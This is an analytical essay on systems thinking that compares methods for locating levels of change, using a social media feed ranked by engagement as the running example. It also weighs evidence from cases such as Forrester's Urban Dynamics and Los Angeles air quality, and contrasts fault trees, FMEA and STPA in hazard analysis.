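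Connections within a system differ in strength, so an analyst can put the boundary where they are weak over the period that matters. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon compared complex systems to a building whose rooms are well insulated from each other. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so someone predicting temperatures over the next hour can study one room alone, but someone predicting them over the next month has to include its neighbours. An analyst studying slow effects therefore needs a wider boundary.

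The analyst can also ask whether an omitted effect could change the decision. A generous upper limit on the effect is enough to check this. If renewing the hiring program's licence takes at most five hours of someone's time, it cannot cancel a saving of 500 hours, so the study can ignore it. The applicants' questionnaires could take 1,000 hours, so they belong in the study, or at least in the list of matters for the decision-maker to judge.

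Engineers often use control to decide where a system ends. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes how the hazard analysis method STPA draws the boundary around the parts of the system over which designers, developers or others have some control. This keeps the work practical, although analysts using STPA can still disagree. Control would be dangerous as the only test, because a firm could exclude a harm by declaring it someone else's business. A company repairing a roof, for example, can fence that roof but not the neighbour's, yet it still has to consider whether tiles might fall on the neighbour.

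For fairness studies, Selbst and colleagues suggest including at least one technical element and one social element, such as the program and the recruiters who use it. The hiring example meets this minimum but does not reveal the people whom all ten firms reject. Ulrich's question about who speaks for those affected but not involved would draw attention to these rejected applicants.

A firm may reasonably decide that it lacks the resources to study nine other employers. It can still record that it left them out and what evidence would justify reconsidering that choice. If each of the ten firms published the name of its screening program, a regulator could find out that they all use the same one and count the applicants it has shut out.

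## Methods for identifying levels of change

After drawing a boundary, an analyst decides where inside it to intervene. A regulator who finds that ten firms share one hiring program could make each firm interview more applicants, require some firms to switch programs, or challenge the belief that a program can measure merit. These proposals target different levels of change, which are the layers of a system where an intervention can act. Several methods sort proposals by level, but they use "level" in three senses.

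Depth of cause is how far an explanation lies behind what people notice. Strength of leverage is how much a system changes for a given effort. Scale of social organisation is how much of society something covers, from one workshop to a whole economy.

Causal depth, leverage and scale often do not go together. The large generation born after the Second World War is a deep cause of today's pension costs, but it offers no leverage, because nobody can stop people ageing. A fuel tax covers a whole country, yet Meadows counted taxes among the weakest places to intervene. An engineer's mistaken belief about users can be a deep cause of a product's faults, even though only one person holds it.

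The iceberg model and causal layered analysis distinguish levels of change by depth of cause. Meadows's leverage points, and the four groups other researchers made from them, distinguish levels by strength of leverage. The multi-level perspective distinguishes them mainly by scale. These methods can be compared by applying each to the same design decision, a social media company's choice to rank its feed by predicted engagement.

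### The iceberg model

The management scholar Peter Senge distinguished between explanations by events, by patterns and by structures in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). The iceberg model, which teachers and consultants often use in workshops, adds a fourth level, mental models. The analyst starts from something visible and asks four questions in order:

1. Event: what happened?
2. Pattern: what has been happening over time?
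3. Structure: which rules, incentives, physical arrangements or feedback loops produce the pattern?
4. Mental models: which beliefs keep the structure in place?

Suppose a false, angry post about a town's mayor reaches a million people. The social media company can respond to this event by deleting the post. A year of data then shows a pattern in which angry posts regularly reach more people than calm ones, so the company could hire extra moderators before elections. The structure behind the pattern is a loop in which the ranking formula promotes posts that draw replies, and writers notice this and write more of them. The company could change the formula. Managers keep it because they believe a click shows what a user wants, and they could start asking users instead.

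The result is a page with an explanation and a possible response at each level, but no step in the procedure tests the explanations. A group that blamed an increasingly angry public would have drawn a different iceberg diagram from the same event. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter, helps to decide between the two explanations, but it does not test the claim about writers.

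### From nine places to twelve

Meadows's list of leverage points began at a meeting in the 1990s about new global trade rules, including the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization. She thought that people were inventing a huge system with no idea how it would behave, and that the controls under discussion were far too weak. By her own account, she walked to the flip chart and wrote nine "Places to Intervene in a System". Nonprofit Quarterly has reprinted her 1997 article explaining them.

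Meadows's original nine leverage points were, from weakest to strongest, numbers, material stocks and flows, balancing loops, reinforcing loops, information flows, rules, self-organisation, goals, and the mindset from which everything else arises. Her 1999 version listed twelve, giving separate places to three ideas already in the earlier article: delays, which she had treated as a kind of number; buffers, which she had treated as part of the material stocks; and the power to transcend mindsets, which she had added as item 0.

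In 1999 Donella Meadows also described the flip chart differently, with power over the rules as item 3 and material flows ranked above the feedback loops. She based the order on her judgement of decades of modelling by many people, not on a calculation, and called it tentative and "slithery".

The table gives the twelve places from weakest to strongest, with a technology example and a possible change to the feed for each:

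| Place to intervene | Technology example | Change to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| 12. Numbers | Lower the legal limit for lead in petrol | Give a comment less weight compared with a like |
| 11. Buffers | Add battery storage to a power grid | Use more of a user's history, so that one angry evening matters less |
| 10. Material stocks and flows | Route a motorway around a city | Admit only posts from accounts the user follows |
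| 9. Delays | Collect reports of drug side effects weekly | Learn from clicks more slowly |
| 8. Balancing loops | Raise a road charge as traffic builds up | Show less of a topic the more a user has just seen |
| 7. Reinforcing loops | Limit how many groups can receive a forwarded message | Reduce the extra viewers that each share brings |
| 6. Information flows | Put the electricity meter in the hall instead of the basement | Tell users why each post appeared |
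| 5. Rules | Make carmakers liable for crashes in self-driving mode | Require an alternative feed without profiling |
| 4. Self-organisation | Let any firm build apps for a phone | Let users install ranking programs made by others |
| 3. Goals | Plan transport for access to jobs instead of speed | Stop judging the feed by how long people stay |
| 2. Mindset | See streets as places for people, not channels for cars | Stop assuming that a click shows what someone wants |
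| 1. Transcending mindsets | Treat every such view of streets as replaceable | Be ready to revise any theory of what users want |

To apply the list, an analyst maps the stocks, flows and loops, writes down possible interventions, and ranks them by which of the twelve things each one changes. Meadows warned that the list was not a recipe, and a rank does not show in which direction to make a change. Making the feed learn from clicks faster and making it learn more slowly both change a delay, so they have the same rank. Forrester liked to tell of companies where people had found the leverage point by intuition but were all pushing it in the wrong direction.

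Changes to numbers can also be hard to classify. Meadows made an exception for numbers that set off something higher on the list, such as an interest rate, which controls the strength of a reinforcing loop. The weight the program gives to comments can do the same. Suppose every 100 viewers of a post leave 2 comments, and the program shows the post to 40 more people for each comment. The first 100 viewers then bring 80 more, who bring 64 more, and the post fades after reaching about 500 people. If each comment brings 60 people instead, the first 100 viewers bring 120, who bring 144, and the audience grows until the program runs out of people to show the post to. An analyst could reasonably classify this change under numbers or under reinforcing loops.

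Staff changes raise a similar problem. Meadows counted hiring and firing as adjustments to numbers, because new people usually work under the old rules and goals. She made an exception for a leader who can change the whole system's goal. Replacing the head of the feed team would therefore rank at the bottom, but appointing a chief executive who stopped judging the feed by advertising income would rank near the top.

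### Four groups instead of twelve

In 2017 the sustainability researcher David Abson and colleagues combined the twelve places into four groups. *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations* sets out which places belong to each:

- Parameters (places 12 to 10) are quantities and physical elements, such as taxes, stocks and road networks.
- Feedbacks (9 to 7) are the interactions that drive the system from within, including delays.
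- Design (6 to 4) covers information flows, rules and the power to reorganise.
- Intent (3 to 1) covers goals, values and the worldview behind them.

The analyst judges how deep an intervention goes by asking whether it changes a system's parameters, feedbacks, design or intent. Parameters and feedbacks count as shallow, and design and intent as deep. The researchers expect deep changes to achieve more. In a conservation example from *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability*, protecting more land changes a parameter, giving species a right to persist changes the design, and respecting nature instead of exploiting it changes the goal.

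Giving comments a new weight in the feed is a parameter change, and damping the effect of shares is a feedback change. Letting users or outside auditors decide how the ranking works changes the design. Judging the feed by something other than attention changes the intent.

Four groups are quicker to use than Meadows's twelve places to intervene, but they combine unlike things. A parking fee and a road network are both parameters, but a council can change the fee in a week and may need decades to rebuild the roads. Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, kept the longer list for a similar reason. They point out that "system structure", a level in two other short versions of the list, covers buildings, relationships and information flows, which probably need different interventions.

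Real interventions also tend to span several groups of leverage points. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* describes the groups as nested: goals shape the design, the design determines the feedback, and the feedback affects which parameters people can or should adjust. *Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes* proposes four leverage points and finds that they span both the deep and shallow groups. Small-scale farming, for example, depends on land and fertiliser, but also on the rules and goals that allow it.

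Michielsen, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence*, used the groups to score 524 studies that applied technology such as camera traps and drones to wildlife management. A study earned 2 points for acting on parameters, 3 for feedbacks, 4 for design and 5 for intent, or 1 point for only mentioning any of them. It earned 2 more for explaining how the levels interact. The objectives included parameters in 93.5 per cent of the studies and intent in 0.6 per cent.

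The number of points awarded in each case is an assumption, and it can give odd results. For example, a study that acts only on design scores 4 points, the same as a study that mentions all four groups in passing and acts on none of them.

### Causal layered analysis

*Causal Layered Analysis* (Inayatullah, 1998) introduced a workshop method for exploring alternative futures. Participants examine an issue at four layers, asking at each what the problem is, what would solve it, who could solve it, and where people usually read about it. They then return to the surface layer to see which policies follow from the deeper ones, and develop the differences into alternative scenarios.

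One early use was a 1993 workshop in Thailand that discussed Bangkok's traffic:

| Layer | Bangkok's traffic | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Litany: the problem as headlines describe it | Traffic and pollution, so hire transport consultants | Social media makes people angry, so the government should act |
| Social causes | Too few roads, so build more | Advertisers pay for attention, so regulators and companies should agree on other measures of success |
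| Worldview | Cities and Western-style growth seem superior, so decentralise the economy | Clicks seem to show what people want, so user groups should argue for other evidence |
| Myth or metaphor | What it means to be Thai, so value local self-reliance | The feed is a shop window, so artists or leaders should offer another image, such as a library |

A metaphor in the last layer can suggest practical features, even though this layer may look remote from policy. For example, a shopkeeper wants passers-by to keep looking, whereas a librarian helps visitors find what they came for and lets them leave.

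Inayatullah also expects people to look to different actors for a solution at each layer. They look to the government or corporations at the litany layer, partnerships at the social layer, voluntary associations at the worldview layer, and leaders or artists at the myth layer. This list of possible actors is useful to a policymaker even if the layers are debatable.

The method includes no check on causal claims. The Bangkok group listed "too few roads" as a social cause, although new roads can attract new traffic. The participants also limit how deep the discussion goes. Inayatullah reports that his least satisfying case involved senior university managers facing a funding cut. They could hardly discuss money in anything but administrative terms, because their jobs depended on it. Managers at a company that earns its revenue from advertising might have the same trouble discussing engagement.

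Inayatullah does not rank any layer above the others, but *Myth in CLA* reports that users widely regard the myth layer as the most valuable. The paper also proposes dividing "myth" into two Chinese terms, one for a core belief and one for a heroic myth, so the number of useful layers may depend on the workshop's language.

### Niches, regimes and landscape

In 2002, the Dutch innovation scholar Frank Geels set out the multi-level perspective to explain how one technology replaces another over decades. It has three levels. The regime is the established way of meeting a need, including the technology, the firms, the rules and the users' habits. Niches are sheltered settings, such as a subsidised market, where people can develop an alternative before it can compete. The landscape consists of outside conditions that nobody in the regime can change quickly, such as wars, migration and oil prices.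 The levels differ in stability as well as scale, because a practice that many people share is harder to change.

An analyst first decides what the regime is, then lists the pressures on it from the landscape and judges how mature the niches are. Finally, the analyst examines timing, since a niche has its best chance when outside pressure has weakened the regime. The result is a history of a transition or a judgement about whether one is likely.

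Geels (2002) studied how steamships replaced sailing ships. Steamships were first used on rivers, in harbours and to carry subsidised mail. Mass emigration from Europe then increased demand for transatlantic passages, and the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, suited steamships much better than sailing ships.

For the feed, the regime includes the large platforms, their advertisers, the tools that measure attention, and people who earn a living by writing for the algorithm. Mastodon, a social network that runs on many separate servers, began as a niche. Public alarm about children's phone use is part of the landscape. An analyst using this method would pay little attention to one company's new ranking formula and ask whether a small network is ready to take users when the large platforms lose public support.

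Whether a change counts as a regime change depends on how the analyst defines the regime. Frans Berkhout, Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling objected in 2004 that a change of regime at one level can be a minor adjustment at another. For instance, a move from coal to gas is a transition for someone studying coal power but a change of fuel for someone studying the whole electricity supply.

### One feed, five classifications

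Each method leads most naturally to a different kind of change in the feed:

| Method | Likely change | Who could make it | When an effect might be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg model | Stop rewarding posts for drawing replies | Managers and engineers | Days for what users see, weeks for their attitudes |
| Meadows's list | Stop judging the feed by how long people stay | Owners and the chief executive | Months, after a redesign |
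| Abson's four groups | Give users or auditors power over the ranking | Legislators or owners | A year or more |
| Causal layered analysis | Replace the image of the feed as a shop window | Artists, leaders and user groups | Years, and hard to trace to a cause |
| Multi-level perspective | Help small networks with other business models to grow | Funders, legislators and users | Years for a small network, decades for the whole market |

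The times are rough estimates. The shortest have some experimental support, since Piccardi and colleagues measured a change in feelings towards the opposing party after ten days. The longest are based on histories such as that of the steamship.

The methods also place the same intervention at different levels. Suppose the company stops ranking posts by predicted engagement and instead uses a prediction of whether users will later say a post was worth their time. In the iceberg model, this is a change of structure. On Meadows's list, it looks like a change of goal, which is near the top. But Meadows distinguished the goals of single loops, such as a thermostat setting, from the goals of whole systems, and gave great leverage only to the latter. If the system is the ranking program, the company has changed the goal of the whole system. If the system is the company, which still wants advertising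 income, the change is closer to a new goal for a single loop. In the multi-level perspective, the regime has barely changed, because advertisers still pay for attention.

An intervention can be small in scale but high in leverage. For example, a grant to a small network that lets its users write their own ranking programs belongs at the niche level, the smallest of Geels's levels. But the grant also supports self-organisation, which Meadows ranks as the fourth most powerful place to intervene in a system.

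The European Union's requirement for a feed without profiling is a change of rules on Meadows's list, so it counts as deep in Abson's grouping. In causal layered analysis, it belongs with the social causes, only one layer below the headlines. Anyone who calls an intervention deep should therefore say which method they used and where they drew the boundary.

### Whether analysts agree

A ranking is of limited use if two people applying it to the same proposals get different results. There is little evidence on how consistently people apply Meadows's list or its shorter versions.

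Taheem and colleagues applied eleven of the twelve places to ten English local authorities' plans for tackling obesity. One researcher coded the plans and discussed the coding with colleagues. Most actions fell under numbers, and the team acknowledged that many of those under rules could also count as numbers, because they were recommended standards that nobody had to follow. The paper lists promoting the living wage and giving out food vouchers both as buffers and as ways of slowing a reinforcing loop.

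*Goal alignment and unintended consequences of accountable care*, a study of public health insurance in Oregon, used a similar procedure. The two analysts who had worked on the interviews also matched the findings to Meadows's list, and other team members reviewed the result. Such discussion can settle disagreements, but it does not measure how often they occurred.

Reported results are more encouraging for the Intervention Level Framework, which reduces Meadows's list to five levels. According to *Using systems thinking and the Intervention Level Framework to analyse public health*, earlier work by Malhi and colleagues showed that people can use it to sort activities reproducibly. Having only five levels reduces the number of borderline cases they can disagree about.

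Michielsen and colleagues had 111 articles scored twice, by different reviewers. The two scores differed by an average of 1.11 points on a scale of 0 to 16, which the researchers call high reliability. But the score combined the depth of an intervention with the sophistication of its technology, so it does not show how often reviewers chose the same level. The reviewers had also met several times to align their judgements. Most scores were low, with averages between 3 and 4 and a standard deviation of about 2 for each of the two components. Two unrelated scores for either component would typically be only about 2 points apart, so a gap of 1.11 is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if scores were spread across the full scale.

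*Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* describes a better design for such a test. Its framework sorts health measures by how much they demand of the people who receive them, which is a different question from depth of change. The researchers recruited 22 experts who had not taken part in the previous stage and had two of them independently code each of 53 interventions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

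kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters here because most interventions fall into the same group. Two analysts who each label 90 per cent of proposals as parameters and 10 per cent as something deeper would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of proposals even if they assigned the labels at random. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, kappa is only 0.17.

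A social media company could run the same test with fifty proposals for changing its feed. It would have to tell every analyst whether "the system" means the ranking program or the whole company. Otherwise, the results would mix disagreement about the system's boundary with disagreement about the levels of change.

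## Whether deeper interventions achieve more

Even if analysts agreed on how deep a proposal goes, they would still need to know whether a deep intervention deserves more effort than a shallow one. Meadows thought that it usually does. Written out in steps, the case runs as follows:

1. Goals and beliefs shape a system's rules, and the rules shape its feedback loops.
2. Feedback loops matter more to what a system does than single numbers.
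3. Changing whatever shapes the rest changes more than adjusting the rest.
4. Deliberate action can reach goals and beliefs.
5. So people who want to change a system should put their effort there.

Meadows called her first list "not exactly tightly reasoned" and warned that exceptions could move any item up or down the ranking.

### Goals, loops and numbers

Goals affect rules. A city that judges its transport by how fast cars move will write different parking rules from one that judges it by how many jobs people can reach. But rules also affect goals. When Stockholm began a trial in 2006 that charged drivers to enter the centre, about a third of residents supported the idea. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, and by 2011, after residents had lived with the charge, support had reached about 70 per cent, according to the Swedish transport researcher Jonas Eliasson.

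A new goal also does not determine the specific rules for pursuing it. Two governments that both want fewer road deaths can set different speed limits. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, accept that environmental awareness often fails to produce action, and that new values do not always bring better environmental results. A deep change can also be harmful, as it would be if a government gave up clean air as a goal in favour of cheap fuel.

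Simulation gives some support to the claim that feedback loops matter more than numbers. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) models a lender and two groups of borrowers, one more likely to repay than the other. Changing the length of the loans, which the paper treats as a structural change, had more long-term effect on the groups' average credit scores than halving the score needed for a loan. This is one simplified model, so it can't show that structural changes usually matter more.

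Forrester went further and held that complex systems barely respond to changes in most parameters. The management consultant William Patterson objected, in Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, that this was a property of Forrester's models and not necessarily of the world. Every variable in the models sat inside a feedback loop that could counteract a change. Patterson compared this to modelling a heated building without the thermostat's dial. Someone who tries to cool the building by opening a window next to the thermostat makes the heating work harder, and the rest of the building gets hotter. Turning down the dial, which changes a single number, would have cooled the building.

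Meadows's exception for numbers that cross into a range where they set off something deeper also has a formal version. In *Navigating simplicity and complexity of social-ecological systems* (2024), changing a number can create a new stable state, a level to which the system returns after a small disturbance. Suppose a small social network has x thousand users. A fifth of them leave each month, and newcomers, also in thousands, join at the rate

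joiners = a × x² ÷ (x² + 100)

Here a is the maximum number of people, in thousands, who can join in a month. If a is below 4, more people leave than join at every network size, so the network eventually loses all its users. Raising a from 3 to 3.9 only delays the collapse. At a = 5, a network that starts with fewer than 5,000 users still collapses, but one that starts with more settles at 20,000, even though no rule, goal or feedback loop structure has changed. Whether a small adjustment is worth making therefore depends on where the threshold is, which can't be determined from the adjustment's rank on a list of interventions.

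### Multiplying effect by chance

Deliberate action sometimes changes the deeper layers of a system. The Montreal Protocol changed the rules for a whole industry, which are deep in Abson's grouping. Beliefs are harder to change, and Meadows wrote that the higher the leverage point, the more strongly a system resists change. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* explains that deep changes are harder because they are less tangible, threaten established interests and often require several organisations to act together. A canteen manager, for example, can rearrange the menu but cannot stop food companies from pursuing profit. Taheem and colleagues left the deepest of Meadows's leverage points out of their study of English obesity plans because they thought local councils were unlikely to intervene there.

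Comparing interventions therefore means multiplying the size of each effect by the chance of achieving it. A deep intervention with a 2 per cent chance of a change worth 100 has an expected value of 2, while a shallower one with an 80 per cent chance of a change worth 5 has an expected value of 4. The deep intervention has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 4 per cent, and nobody can reliably tell 2 per cent from 6 per cent for a campaign that will happen once.

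Someone choosing where to work also needs to know how much their own effort adds. If a year's work raises the deep option's chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent, it adds 1 to that option's expected value. If the same work raises the shallow option's chance from 80 to 84 per cent, it adds 0.2. The year is then better spent on the deep option, even though that option's total expected value is lower. This can happen when many people already work on the shallow option and few on the deep one.

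The right place to intervene is also hard to find. *Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) describes detecting high-leverage points in complex system dynamics models as "exceedingly difficult", even though the modeller can inspect every equation. People working from a diagram and a discussion have less information.

### Urban Dynamics and the demolished housing projects

One of Meadows's own examples of leverage came from Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which claimed that subsidised low-income housing harms cities. She wrote that a city and its poor residents would be better off with less of it. But the amount of housing is a physical stock, which belongs near the bottom of her list of leverage points. If Forrester was right, the example counts against her ranking.

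The model has nine stocks and 22 flows covering businesses, housing and people, according to Clancy and Zaini's *Questioning Forrester's Ethics*. A new enterprise in the model becomes a mature business after about 12 years, declines after another 20 and disappears after another 30 (The Harvard Crimson, 1971). The simulation runs for 250 years, starting from mostly empty land. After about a century, the land fills up and construction slows. Ageing homes then hold more people on lower incomes, while ageing businesses offer fewer jobs.

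Cheap housing makes this worse in the model because vacant homes attract newcomers. In *Slum dynamics*, Bartelet explains that vacant homes are one of five factors that draw underemployed people to the city. Forrester tested job creation, job training, financial aid and low-cost housing, and found that each helped at first but later left the city worse off. His remedy was to demolish 5 per cent of the worst housing each year and encourage new businesses.

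The argument assumes that people keep arriving until the city is no more attractive than anywhere else. This raises a boundary problem, because the model does not track people outside the city. Suppose a city of 100,000 has 10,000 poor residents, and another 2,000 poor people move in because they can earn more there. The city's poverty rate rises from 10 to 11.8 per cent even if no existing resident loses anything and every newcomer gains. The assumption of free movement also fitted American cities of the time badly. Clancy and Zaini point out that property covenants and discriminatory lending confined Black residents to narrow areas, and criticise the model for leaving Black people out.

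Other critics wanted evidence for the equations. Gray, Pessel and Varaiya (1972), in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, reran the model with changes to key parameters and questioned how anyone could validate it. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for a two-year attempt to validate it. Alfeld, who directed the work, recalls in *Urban dynamics* that the department's advisers rejected nearly every relationship in the model for lack of published data or references. His team adjusted a few parameters until the model matched the historical growth of Lowell, a declining mill town in Massachusetts, but had no hard data to check the model's housing and employment figures.

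Lowell's leaders used the model's results in deciding to keep land for employers. The school board declined to buy an empty factory cheaply, and a company later moved 1,000 jobs there. Alfeld admits that nobody could separate the model's effect from other influences on the town's decisions, though he was sure it had helped.

Meadows defended Forrester by pointing out that cities had since torn down many of the housing projects. But a demolition shows only that officials wanted a building gone, perhaps because of crime or neglected repairs. The largest federal demolition programme, HOPE VI, targeted the most distressed projects, so its results are weak evidence about public housing in general. The programme also built new subsidised and market-rate housing with some of the $16.7 billion it spent at 262 sites between 1993 and 2010, according to Opportunity Insights (2025), a research group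 at Harvard.

The programme's effects do not fit Forrester's explanation well either. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, found that adults in the rebuilt public housing earned no more than before, though Forrester's argument about land and jobs suggests that they would. Each year that children spent in a rebuilt unit, however, raised their adult earnings by 2.8 per cent (Opportunity Insights, 2026). Chetty and colleagues attribute much of this gain to more contact with better-off neighbours.

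Studies of what happened after cities built public housing are a better test. *Building Segregation* (Bressler, 2025) matched neighbourhoods that received projects with similar ones in the same county that did not. Incomes and rents fell substantially in the project neighbourhoods, but incomes nearby fell only modestly. This is evidence of local harm, but Forrester's claim was about the whole city. *The Local Economic Effects of Public Housing in the United States, 1940–1970* (Shester, 2013) found lower family incomes in 1970 in counties with a lot of public housing, but no negative effects in 1950 or 1960.

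Harm that takes decades to appear would fit Forrester's theory. But according to Bressler, the authorities also tightened income limits, gave priority to the neediest applicants and let cheaply built projects decay. Those decisions may have caused damage that Forrester attributes to the number of homes.

Forrester's preferred remedy has some support. Collins and Shester (2010), in *The Economic Effects of Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal*, estimate that the federal clearance programme of 1949 to 1974 generally had positive economic effects on cities. But a city-wide average does not show what happened to the families who lost their homes. Public housing as the United States built and ran it probably harmed some places, but the evidence does not show that Forrester's feedback loops caused the harm.

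### Los Angeles air

Meadows placed air quality standards among the numbers at the bottom of her list. To show how little such numbers achieve, she wrote that after decades of the world's strictest standards, Los Angeles air was "less dirty" but still not clean. This example can be checked against later measurements.

Levels of volatile organic compounds, which come from petrol and exhaust and help to form smog, fell by about 98 per cent in Los Angeles between the 1960s and 2010, according to research by Carsten Warneke and colleagues (2012). They fell by half between 2002 and 2010 alone. Fuel use in the city roughly tripled over the whole period, so the pollution per litre fell by more than 99 per cent.

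Children's lung function also improved. James Gauderman and colleagues (2015) followed three groups of children in the Los Angeles region as nitrogen dioxide and fine particle levels declined. The share with clearly poor lung function at age 15 fell from 7.9 per cent in the group studied from 1994 to 1998 to 6.3 per cent in the 1997–2001 group and 3.6 per cent in the 2007–2011 group. Other changes between the groups could explain part of the difference, although the researchers adjusted for several of them.

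Ozone is the main exception. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the region exceeded the federal limit on 157 days in 2020, the most since 1997. Ozone forms in sunlight from other pollutants, so its levels do not fall in proportion to emissions. The year 2020 also had extreme heat and wildfires.

Meadows was therefore right that the air was not clean, and on many summer days it still is not. But the example is weak evidence that standards achieve little, since the air improved greatly while people kept driving. It fits her exception better than her ranking, because carmakers could meet a mild limit by tuning their engines, but a strict one pushed them to fit catalytic converters. One could also credit the rule that lets California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, but that rule cleaned the air only through the limits the state then set.

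### What reviews of real interventions measure

A few cases cannot show whether deep interventions achieve more on average. Dorninger and colleagues reviewed 301 empirical studies of attempts or proposals to make food and energy systems more sustainable, and sorted the interventions into Abson's four groups:

| Group | Share of classifications |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 41% |
| Feedbacks | 17% |
| Design | 37% |
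| Intent | 5% |

An intervention could belong to more than one group. Interventions that produce new knowledge, which count as changes to information flows, made up the largest part of the design group. Without them, the share of deep interventions would look much smaller. Dorninger and colleagues suspect that researchers have a natural bias towards recommending more research.

They conclude that goals and rules deserve more attention, but their data show how often people study each kind of intervention, not how well it works. They recorded the type of outcome each paper described, including outcomes that were only proposed, and did not compare the size of the effects. Lower emissions came largely from parameter changes, while changes in norms came mostly from interventions on intent. Neither result settles whether deeper interventions achieve more, because researchers can measure emissions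 within a short project, and people who set out to change values can be expected to report a change in values.

Newer work mostly has the same limitation. *Applying a systems thinking approach* ranks ways to improve foodborne disease surveillance in Africa by the impact that Meadows's list assigns to each level, so it assumes the disputed claim. Michielsen and colleagues also gave wildlife studies higher scores for deeper interventions, regardless of how the animals fared.

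In *Urban futures*, Angheloiu and Tennant used Meadows' list of leverage points to sort the interventions that academic writers on cities recommend. Their results show which kinds of intervention those writers favour. Gates, Vidueira and colleagues (2025) reviewed 102 works on systems change from several fields and found little debate about which changes would be desirable.

*Goal alignment and unintended consequences of accountable care* comes closer to testing whether deeper interventions achieve more because it examines a reform Oregon had already carried out. Its researchers found barriers and unintended consequences at every depth they identified, so deep changes also had side effects. They did not compare how much patients benefited from changes at different depths.

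A fair comparison would have analysts classify interventions by depth before anyone knew the results, then measure effects and costs on the same scale. It would also have to count failed attempts. Researchers can study a lower speed limit even if it doesn't work, but a campaign to change the goals of a city's transport system may fail without producing a policy. A review that includes only adopted policies would miss those failures and make deep interventions look more effective than they are.

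## Analysing hazards in a whole system

Before building a system, engineers try to work out how it might hurt people, a process called hazard analysis. The two methods they use most, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), both start from parts that break. They can therefore miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part did what its specification required.

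### Fault trees and FMEA

Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1961 to find the combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top of the page and works down through its causes. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reproduces a tree for a hot-water tank from the original study. The tank bursts if its relief valve sticks and the gas fails to shut off. The gas fails to shut off if the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails. That makes three minimal combinations of failures, and the relief valve appears in all of them, so it deserves attention first.

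Given failure rates for the parts, an analyst can use the tree to calculate the probability of a burst. Suppose each of the four parts has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the three gas-control parts fails is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Multiplying this by the 1 per cent chance that the fourth part also fails gives a chance of a burst of about 3 in 10,000. But if limescale tends to block the valve and coat the sensor at the same time, the chance could approach 1 in 100. Engineers on the space shuttle Challenger originally treated a rubber seal and its backup as independent, but cold and mechanical pressure affected both, and both failed in 1986.

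Fault trees also grow quickly. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, describes two pumps, either of which can fill a tank alone. If each pump can fail in four ways, even this small system has 16 minimal combinations of failures that leave the tank short of water.

FMEA works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists every part, how it can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole. This suits reliability work, such as planning spare parts for a machine with thousands of components. But it considers one failure at a time, and many of the failures it examines are harmless.

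Both methods define a failure as a departure from the specification, so neither prompts the analyst to check whether the specification itself is unsafe. In their handbook on the hazard analysis method STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a Tupolev airliner that touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate, so the software kept the thrust reversers locked, as specified for an aircraft in flight. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

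An FMEA might have included a broken weight switch, which would also have locked the reversers. But the natural remedy would have been to add a spare switch, which probably would not have activated either after such a soft landing.

People fit even less well into these methods. A fault tree treats a worker's action as a success or a failure with some probability. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, operators bypassed the required venting system. Thomas points out that their supervisors had encouraged this because it shortened the start-up and had worked many times before. Assigning a probability to the operators' "error" would have hidden the reason for it, which managers could have changed.

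### Normal accidents or failures of control

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems cannot be made safe. Their parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect or cannot see (interactive complexity), and one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Sooner or later, small failures in such a system will combine in a way that nobody understands in time to prevent an accident. Perrow called such accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

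Perrow did not think that better management would solve the problem. An organisation cannot fully provide both the on-the-spot improvisation that complexity requires and the strict central rules that tight coupling requires. Safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep other risky technologies with restrictions or improvements.

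Leveson accepts that complexity causes accidents but not that they are inevitable. In her view, an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that safety depends on, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Designers can add the missing control, or simplify the system until they can control it. Her use of "control" includes interlocks, procedures, training, regulation and insurance.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow's leading case, fits both accounts. A relief valve stuck open, but a lamp in the control room made it appear closed, and a gauge made it seem that the reactor had enough water. The operators did not realise that they were losing coolant, and they shut off pumps that the core needed. Perrow saw this as the kind of combination that nobody can reliably foresee. But Thomas notes that both instruments worked as designed, which makes the accident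 a problem of missing feedback. A lamp connected to the valve's actual position would have shown the operators that it was open.

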